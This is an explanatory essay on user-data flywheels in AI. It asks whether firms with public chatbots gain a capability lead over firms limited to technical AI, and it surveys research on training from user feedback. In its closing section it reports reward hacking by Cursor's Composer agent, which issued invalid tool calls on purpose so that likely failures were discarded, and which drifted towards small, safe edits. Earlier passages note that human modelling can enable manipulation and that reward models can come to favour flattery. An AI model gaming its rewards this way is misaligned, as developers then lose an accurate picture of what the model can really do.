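# User data flywheels in AI and the capability gap facing firms limited to technical work

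## What is the flywheel claim, and which firms does it compare?

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product yields data that improves the product, and the improvement attracts more use. Search engines are the usual example: the company learns from people's clicks which results were good, and better results bring in more searchers. In *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, Van Hautte (2024), a start-up founder, applied the idea to AI models. He argued that user data might give a developer the lasting lead that clever architectures and big budgets had not. He expected the firms with the most users to pull ahead within the year, but acknowledged that no company had yet made the loop work.

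In AI safety, some researchers want developers to build AI for science and engineering and to keep it from modelling people. The flywheel claim is an objection to this. A firm that followed the proposal would have no chatbot for the general public, so it would collect less feedback and earn less money. According to the objection, its models would then fall behind those of firms with public chatbots, at science and engineering as well as at conversation.

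The flywheel claim compares a general firm, which offers assistants to people for any purpose, with a restricted firm, which works only on science and engineering AI and offers no general-purpose assistants. It concerns the capability gap between them, which is the difference in what their models can do, measured on technical tasks unless stated otherwise.

### The proposal to keep AI technical

The safety motive comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which uses "human model" for anything a system learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour, whether from stated wishes, observed actions or approval. Their main worry is how people check a system's work. Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI to design a mass transit network for a new city, and its designs for invented test cities look sensible. If the system has learned a lot about transit and nothing about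 people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, a good-looking design is weaker evidence, because the training may have favoured designs that please reviewers over designs that move passengers. The reviewers' judgement is then no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose marks rise but become a steadily worse measure of what the student knows.

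Bugs are the other large worry. A bug that reverses the sign of a system's objective does less damage if the objective is to solve puzzles than if it encodes what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small deviation from the intended design could lead a system to use its knowledge of people to deceive them. They also raise more speculative concerns, including that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself deserve moral consideration.

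They asked for more research on systems that work without human models, rather than a ban on them. They acknowledged that nobody knows how to specify many useful tasks without drawing on human preferences, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on some tasks.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described a concrete version of the idea, called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else.

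Hubinger assesses each proposal's training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. The second is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. STEM AI's obvious weakness is in performance, since confinement to technical problems could "massively limit the applicability" of the system, although Hubinger thinks that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other forms of AI produce. STEM AI would also be less useful to safety researchers, because a system without knowledge of people cannot help align later systems with them. On training, Hubinger considers only how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. The flywheel objection is that even if technical problems are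 easy to learn, a developer without public users may train worse models because it lacks feedback and funds.

The restricted firm in this comparison may train on the same public text as everyone else, and gives up only the general assistant and the users that come with it. Kumar and Garrabrant's advice, read strictly, would also rule out ordinary training on internet text, because they think that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by humans. A firm that followed this stricter rule would have a severe capability problem unrelated to flywheels. The milder rule isolates the effect of having users, but it loses some of the safety benefit, because internet text contains a great deal of information about people.

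### How a model acquires its abilities

Whether users matter depends on where a model's abilities come from. In pretraining, a language model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training is what the developer does afterwards to make the model useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three methods. The developer shows the model examples of instructions and answers, then adjusts it towards the answers people prefer, and then trains it on problems with checkable solutions.

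The last two methods usually rely on reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats, often many times over the same questions. It is much the same for any subject, and the main difference is where the score comes from.

For many requests, no program can compute the score. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good answer is clear, accurate and complete, and there are many ways to write one. So developers collect human judgements about pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions serve as the scores.

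For other requests, a few lines of code can score the response. The code can check whether a model's sum of the primes below 20 is 77, or whether its function for returning Fibonacci numbers passes a set of tests. Lambert and others call this a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a developer can get them, because the program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training tends to exploit its errors. The guide also notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked by a program.

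Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome, which is very nearly a definition of a reward model. So when a general firm trains a reward model on its users' reactions, it is building the kind of thing the restriction exists to avoid. A restricted firm could not solve its problem by buying such data without giving up part of the reason for the restriction.

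On-policy data is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Lambert notes that researchers also use the phrase more loosely, for output from a recent checkpoint of the same model; output from any other model is off-policy. A firm with a popular assistant continuously gets reactions to its own model's answers, including the mistakes, whereas a purchased archive of conversations contains the mistakes of another firm's model. But a restricted firm can generate on-policy data without public users, for example by giving its own model a million mathematics problems and having a checker mark the results.

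According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from pretraining bigger models on more data. This change seems to support the flywheel claim, since post-training is where users' reactions would most naturally enter. But post-training also includes training with verifiable rewards, and the report finds particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science, where checkers are easiest to find, so the shift towards post-training doesn't by itself show whether the flywheel claim is right.

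### The chain of four links

Spelled out, the objection is a chain:

1. Serving people yields data and money that a restricted firm does not get.
2. The data and the money make the general firm's models better.
3. The improvement carries over to technical work.
4. The advantage grows with time.

The objection holds only if every link in it holds. If the general firm collects a great many conversations but they teach its models nothing new, the argument fails after the first link. If the conversations improve the models mainly in tone, tact and formatting, the general firm gets a more pleasant assistant but no lead in chemistry. If the improvement reaches technical work but never grows, the restricted firm has a real but constant disadvantage, not the growing one that the word "flywheel" suggests.

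Developers assert parts of the chain. In 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. It said in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that their data would help future models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning", which covers the second and third links. The statement is part of a request for consent and includes no figures, so it is better evidence of what the company hopes for than of what it has measured.

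### Data, money and the size of the lead

The first link combines two loops. In the data loop, companies use users' messages, ratings and behaviour to improve their models. In the revenue loop, users pay, and the income buys computing power and research for better models. Companies tend to mention both together, as OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) does when it lists revenue and real-world feedback among the returns on adoption.

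The revenue loop and the data loop can run through different customers. A person on a free plan may supply conversations without paying, while a company that buys access for its staff pays but may supply no training data. Anthropic's 2025 change, for example, excluded its commercial services, including Claude for Work and API access. A general firm could therefore have a strong revenue loop and a weak data loop, or the reverse.

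The two losses also call for different remedies. A restricted firm without subscribers might still raise money from investors or governments, or earn it by selling technical work. Hubinger's remark about the value of protein folding suggests that these earnings need not be small. Interaction data (records of what users ask, what the model answers and what users do next) is harder to replace, if it turns out to matter. Researchers could test the data loop by training a model with and without users' reactions and comparing the results. To test the revenue loop, they would look at who paid for the computing power.

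The last link in the flywheel claim is that the general firm's advantage grows over time rather than staying the same size. An advantage would be fixed if, for example, the firm had learned what people commonly ask for and was a few months ahead as a result. It would grow if the better model drew more users, who supplied more data and money, which improved the model further. Friar (2026) claims a growing advantage for OpenAI, writing "The cycle compounds" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

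Whether a flywheel's lead levels off or keeps growing depends on its loop gain, the share of an initial advantage that one turn adds back. If a firm leads by 10 points on some test and the loop gain is one half, the first turn adds 5 points, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and the lead approaches 20. In general, a lead *A* with a loop gain *g* below one levels off at *A*/(1 − *g*), even though every turn adds to it. With a gain of one or more, the lead grows without limit. The formula leaves out copying by rivals. Van Hautte observed in 2024 that a breakthrough could become standard practice within months, and a flywheel has to add to its owner's lead faster than copying reduces it before the owner gets any further ahead.

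### Where the line between the firms blurs

Some products don't fit neatly into either the technical or the general category, and the most important of these is the coding assistant. Its work is highly technical and suits verifiable rewards, because tests either pass or fail. But the company that makes it can also learn from whether users accept its suggestions, rewrite them or complain about them. Anthropic's 2025 request covered sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for people on consumer plans, and Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions.

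If the restriction permits coding assistants, the restricted firm has paying customers and its own data loop in the domain where the capability gap is measured. That probably answers most of the flywheel objection. But a model trained to please programmers learns what they approve of, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about independent audits applies here too, because code that looks right to a reviewer can be easier to write than code that is right. A stricter rule that let the firm train on test results but never on approval would keep more of the safety benefit. The firm would give up part of the data loop but could still sell the product and keep the revenue.

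The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to many tasks. A firm that built nothing else would still count as restricted in this comparison, since it offers no assistant. The transit network in Kumar and Garrabrant's example is harder to classify. Planning one is an engineering problem, but doing it well requires knowing something about when passengers travel and how far they will walk. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

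## How does a user's reaction become a training signal?

The data loop starts with logged conversations, which seldom contain the answer the model should have given. A developer has to work out what each reaction means, express it as a preference or a score, and train the model on the result, and each of these steps can introduce errors.

### From the log to the training set

Each record holds the conversation so far, the model's reply and the user's next message. A chat in which the user answers four replies therefore yields four records. Depending on the product, the log may also hold ratings, edits and whether the user copied the answer.

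Researchers without a product mostly use two public collections. WildChat contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, whose users shared their logs in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday use, with longer conversations and more complex tasks. LMSYS has more edge cases and ill-defined requests, because its users came to test models. The models in both collections are old. WildChat's replies come from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes them off-policy data for any newer model. A company with a live product may therefore get more out of its own logs than the academic experiments suggest.

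Before training, a developer should remove conversations from users who have not agreed to their use, and strip out names and other private details, because a model can later repeat text from its training data. Software can do much of the work of reading the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* analysed a very large sample without any of its economists seeing the content of a message, according to the HBS AI Institute. The paper studied usage, but a developer could label users' reactions in much the same way.

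*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find user reactions by sorting the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 26.5% retried the same request with some feedback, 4.8% repeated it without adding anything, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, so the signal is densest in long conversations where users have not yet got what they wanted.

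These labels contain many mistakes. Liu and colleagues annotated every turn of 108 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. With their best prompt, the model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by 2026 standards, and a company would use a better one.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

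Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating or comment, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or keeping an edit. A complaint typed into the chat falls between the two, but researchers usually count it as implicit because the user is trying to get a better answer rather than rate the last one.

Explicit ratings are easy to interpret but scarce. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's May 2025 post *expanding on sycophancy*. Ratings also measure something narrower than quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, warns that a reward model trained only on "love" reactions would mainly favour a positive tone.

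Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties, using copying as the example. A satisfied user may not copy the answer, so not copying does not necessarily show dissatisfaction. People also rarely copy replies in open conversation, even ones they like, so a reward model that treated copying as approval would favour the kinds of answer that people paste elsewhere.

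Praise is also a biased signal. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it past its safety rules) and praised it to encourage harmful answers. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would be training on some of these. Automatic satisfaction classifiers and users' direct feedback can still agree on broad comparisons. In a passage that National Review quotes from the ChatGPT usage study, both rated messages that ask for information or advice above the rest. An average over many messages can be accurate even if many are misread, but that is little help to a training method that relies on each message separately.

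### Turning a preference into a score

Suppose the developer now has pairs of answers, A and B, and knows which one people preferred. The usual way to connect a reward model's scores with people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of their score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's score.

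If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2, then d is 1.1, e⁻ᵈ is about 0.33, and the probability is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Scores of 7.3 and 6.2 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same request.

The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made more probable. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one.

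*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) keeps the score difference and extends the approach to ratings of how much better one answer is than the other. In chat logs, the user normally sees only one answer, so there is no pair to compare. *WildReward* (2026) therefore places reactions on a four-step scale, from explicit rejection through correction and positive engagement to explicit satisfaction. Its reward model predicts the probability of each step, and the reward is the average of the steps weighted by those probabilities.

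The developer can then use the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, or skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than a frozen copy of the original model is. It puts these scores into the same logistic formula, so training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, the user's reaction changes the model's weights at this step. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model writes.

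In the last step, developers evaluate the new model by running benchmarks and then often testing it on real users. OpenAI describes tests on a small share of users that compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the same kinds of ratings helped train the model, these tests are a poor check on whether the ratings were worth learning from.

### Rewriting answers with users' corrections

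Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested two ways of making preference pairs from WildChat and called the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. In user-guided rewrites, the model uses the user's complaint to revise an unsatisfactory answer. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. User-based rewards cover requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them against a summary of that user's past preferences, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

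The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, one on rewrites and the other on user-based rewards. OpenAI's o3 then compared answers from the untrained model and both trained versions with ChatGPT's original answers for 100 users. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time, the version trained on rewrites 52.0%, and the version trained on rewards 51.3%. In a small human study, both trained versions beat the original in more than 70% of comparisons.

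Users' reactions accounted for only part of this improvement. When the model regenerated its answers without seeing the complaints, and training was otherwise the same, its win rate was 46.3%, so the complaints contributed 5.7 points of a 19.5-point gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of general skill in which a judge model compares answers with reference answers, knowing how users had reacted added less than a point in both comparisons. Rewrites with feedback scored 35.2 and rewrites without it 34.7, from a starting point of 20.9. User-based rewards reached 77.9, and generic rewards that ignored the user's history reached 77.0. The baselines without reactions still trained on users' requests, which may be valuable in themselves.

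Filtering mattered much more. Rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user evaluation with filtering and 2.5 without it. The filter relied on existing reward models, so a developer needs a fairly good idea of what people like before the raw conversations become useful. The model also improved more when trained on conversations from 1,268 users than on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users.

Jin and colleagues also report a clear improvement in reasoning. Average accuracy on four mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. But the feedback was simulated. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions from a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step, wrote complaints such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and had the model revise its work. The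 experiment shows that pointing to an error can be enough to teach mathematics, but not that ordinary users do so reliably. It also has no baseline in which the model retries without the hint.

### The model as its own teacher

A simpler method skips the rewriting. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often fix its answer once it is given the user's complaint. The method, self-distillation, trains the model to respond from the start as it would have if the complaint had been in its context.

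In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have given one word. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each. The researchers show the model the objection and have it recompute the probabilities of the tokens it already wrote. The training signal for each token is:

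ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the probability of continuing after "YES" fell from 0.6 to 0.15 (invented figures), the signal would be ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training would make that continuation less likely. The probability of "YES" would stay the same or rise a little. The feedback therefore applies to the part of the answer that caused the complaint, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

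Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback. All four improved on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The effect on mathematics and coding was mixed. On the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, Qwen3-8B rose from 14.0 to 15.5 and the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8. One version of Olmo3-7B gained 0.3 points and the other did not change. When they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead, its score fell to 13.4. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show whether the training helped or hurt technical ability.

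A further test shows that the logs are valuable for the users' reactions rather than the answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, without using the reactions, cut its mathematics and coding score from 9.0 to 3.1 and roughly halved its AlpacaEval score, because those answers were worse than what the model could already write.

Self-distillation probably does not avoid Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about systems that learn what people approve of, even though it needs no reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond, the method maximises the user's hidden reward, up to a normalising term. They also warn that users could steer a model towards evasive or misleading answers, because the method does not separate honest corrections from malicious ones.

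### When feedback makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the same kind of data. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements for answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or with the complaint included. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the replacements.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, the complaints mostly helped. With WildChat data, they raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users, they lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. The LMSYS data showed the same pattern on WildBench and a weaker one on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues report no separate results for mathematics, reasoning or code.

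They suggest two explanations. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or, since WildBench requests tend to be clear and complete, a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may stop following the instructions it was given.

The papers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the trained model with the untrained one. Liu and colleagues test whether the content of a complaint adds anything once a model has produced a fresh answer, and Jin and colleagues also found that effect to be close to zero on standard benchmarks. The training methods differ too. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored below the original, and self-distillation only shifts the probabilities of particular tokens, while Vicuna and Mistral learned to copy whole answers, including details that made sense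 only to someone who had read the complaint.

### Separating corrections from preferences

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the second explanation. The paper splits each message into single points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had set. A "Spec" is an optional extra, such as a kitchen analogy. A "Null" is anything that gives no reliable direction, including a new request. Qwen3-8B sorted a sample of real feedback from WildFB, a dataset derived from WildChat, into 19% Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null, so less than a fifth of the points justified changing how the model answers everyone.

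In Li and colleagues' selective self-learning method, the model learns the Fix points by self-distillation. A second component uses the Spec points to learn when a finished answer would benefit from an optional change, and otherwise leaves the answer alone. Qwen3-8B scored 82.6 on IFEval before training and 86.4 with the full method, but only 82.9 when it learned both kinds of points by self-distillation. Treating one person's extra wish as a general rule had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Ministral3-14B kept a little under half of its gain when trained the same way.

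They also re-ran the original self-distillation method on their own data, and it made the model worse. The table shows how many points Qwen3-8B scored above or below the untrained model in each study. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, chats selected for feedback (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
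| Self-distillation, random chats (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Self-distillation, re-run on WildFB (Li and colleagues) | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| Selective self-learning on WildFB (Li and colleagues) | +3.2 | +3.9 | −0.2 |

The re-run doesn't refute the original result, because it used a different selection of conversations, trained a small set of added weights, and was done by researchers with a competing method. It does suggest that the gains are fragile. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run all of these methods on one model with the same data and tests, and nobody has done that yet.

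The gains from selective self-learning did not carry over to MMLU-Pro. The second component did not change any of the 12,032 answers, and Ministral3-14B's score barely changed. Li and colleagues point to the mix of conversations, only 7.5% of which involved analysis or reasoning. Nearly 23% involved code, where users' corrections might be most useful, but the study did not include a coding benchmark.

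Their comparison of real and simulated users used another model to judge whether each piece of feedback was relevant, supported, specific and possible to act on. Only 50.4% of real feedback met all four conditions, against 97.0% of simulated feedback. The gap remained after adjusting for the kinds of task, at 54.0% against 96.7%. Experiments with simulated users, including Jin and colleagues' reasoning test, therefore probably overstate what a company would get from the same number of real messages.

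### Learning every night for a year

These experiments all involve one or two rounds of training, but a data loop is supposed to keep running. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp mainly varied the judge.

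In a simulated online shop, a model that learned from the true outcomes rose from about 13 points out of 100 to 63 in two weeks, and a longer run stayed near that level for a year. Models that judged their own attempts improved for about a week and then declined. Five of these models also read the customer's words, and they ended the year averaging 5 points, below where they started.

Kongsilp then tried a separate model that read only the customer's reaction. One version counted politeness as approval. When the shopping assistant had bought nothing and the customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me", this version recorded a success with 92% confidence. Three of five lives collapsed after learning from one to three such messages on the first night. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and four of its five lives stayed close to the true-outcome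 model for two weeks. By day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22 points, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. They had been learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty for the true-outcome model, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether having fewer attempts to learn from caused the decline.

Across 97 of the two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The models were also tiny, they mostly learned to complete a purchase in the shop, and every customer was simulated. Kongsilp did not test mathematics, reasoning or code. A large company that checks each update before release would probably catch a collapse like this, so the study is better evidence about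 which reactions are safe to learn from than about how commercial models will perform over time.

In the most telling experiment, simulated customer service users could not see whether the agent had really changed the booking or cancelled the flight. The feedback reader correctly classified these customers as sincerely grateful, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on the customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall rate, to 13%, because most of the successes came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others. On airline tasks, training on true outcomes raised the success rate from 28% to 35%, while training on reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%. A better reader of reactions could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know that the agent had failed.

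## What have companies gained by training on live users?

Few companies have published figures on what live users added to their models. Meta has described two projects with its chatbots, Cursor has described two models in its code editor, and OpenAI has explained an update it had to withdraw. All three relied on A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new model and others the old one, then compare how the two groups behave. These tests show how real people respond to a model, which experiments on old chat logs cannot do. But they mostly measure behavior such as how often people return or whether they keep a suggestion, and a model can improve on those measures without getting better at chemistry or programming.

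### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot characters

The most detailed account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose open model, and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight after the public launch in July 2024.

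For every version, Meta collected conversations with the current model. Trained annotators then chose between alternative replies. Meta trained reward models on those choices and used the reward models to train the next chat model. It then gave the new model to about 10% of users for a week, with another 10% as the control group.

Meta tracked both the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity over the week among users who were active at all. The best breadth result was a gain of 8.8%. If the average person in the control group was active on 2 days of the week (an invented figure), that gain would raise the average to about 2.18 days.

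The table shows the eight public versions. The win rates show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's, first on users' conversations and then on conversations with Meta's own testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
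| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight models in the study by Nie and colleagues beat the baseline in both breadth and depth. They report seven, but the seven models that rose in breadth were not the same seven that rose in depth. Allowing for the margins of error, only four models clearly rose in both (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). That is still a good record for a product with millions of users, and the gains in depth are large.

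Some of the gains had little to do with learning from users. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, roughly all of that version's gain. In version 10 the model began offering images unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement. Any company could have added these features without a data loop, although users' conversations may have helped the model learn when users would want an image.

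Annotators and in-house testers were enough to produce other gains before the public had access. Between versions 2 and 7, the model's score on the IFEval instruction-following test rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 7.5%. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred version 3 to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time and version 7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time.

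### What the users contributed

The annotators' choices remained the main reward after the launch. Nie and colleagues could control the quality of annotators' judgements, but found users' reactions too noisy even after heavy filtering.

Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback. Only continuing and thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and Meta used them only to select training data. The chat model generated several replies to a real user's message, and Meta ranked them by the reward model's scores, with the predicted reactions as extra scores. It kept the best reply as a training example if it scored above a threshold.

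Meta had specific reasons for keeping the reactions out of reinforcement learning:

- People tend to skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- They also give it at the end of a chat, among the thank-yous and good-nights, so the predictor favoured flattery.
- Positive reactions are much more common in some uses than in others, so it could score well by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply.
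- It also gave too much weight to how the user had felt earlier in the conversation.

Users' conversations were more useful than their reactions. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions, and compared them in an A/B test. The fresher prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. By comparison, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%. The test is probably the cleanest production evidence for the data loop, since only the age of the prompts differed and a firm without users can't get such fresh prompts. It doesn't show how much worse a model would do with no user prompts.

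Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on 54.6% of the live-chat comparisons in the late December batch, where guessing would score 50%. After Meta added December's data, agreement rose to 66.9%, but it barely rose on older batches. The steady supply of conversations seems to have helped Meta keep up with its current users more than it improved Meta's overall understanding of them.

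Live use also helped companies find and fix faults, which is an undramatic benefit of having users but perhaps the most believable one. Meta found that the model often answered Hindi speakers in English, built training data from those failures, and cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%.

Training on a company's own chat logs can reinforce its model's earlier habits, because the logs contain the model's past replies. When Meta removed every emoji from the text given to its reward model, the chat model's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it was imitating its own earlier replies in the conversation history. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

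### Faster loops in a code editor

Meta's versions came roughly two to six weeks apart. Cursor updates its models several times a day, and it works in programming, where a user's reaction depends more on the quality of the work.

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the training method. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the editor records whether the user accepted or rejected each suggestion, so Cursor needs no annotators to score them.

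In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

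The method needs on-policy data, so after every update Cursor has to release the new model and collect fresh suggestions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A firm without a product could not run this loop.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming that programmers gave both models about the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from fewer unwanted suggestions. That makes the editor better, but it isn't evidence that Tab learned to write code it could not write before.

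Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that companies mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and that the hardest thing to simulate is the person giving the instructions. Live training uses real people instead. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs its benchmarks to check that nothing has got noticeably worse.

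In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how many five-hour cycles these gains took, so the rate of improvement is unknown.

Whether an edit survives is a better measure of technical quality than whether someone keeps chatting, because programmers delete code that doesn't work. But survival also depends on what the agent attempts. More of an agent's edits will survive if it sticks to small, safe ones, and Composer at one point learned to do something close to that.

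### How models gamed live rewards

Reward gaming, usually called reward hacking, is when a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Both of Composer's tricks exploited how Cursor turned behaviour into scores.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

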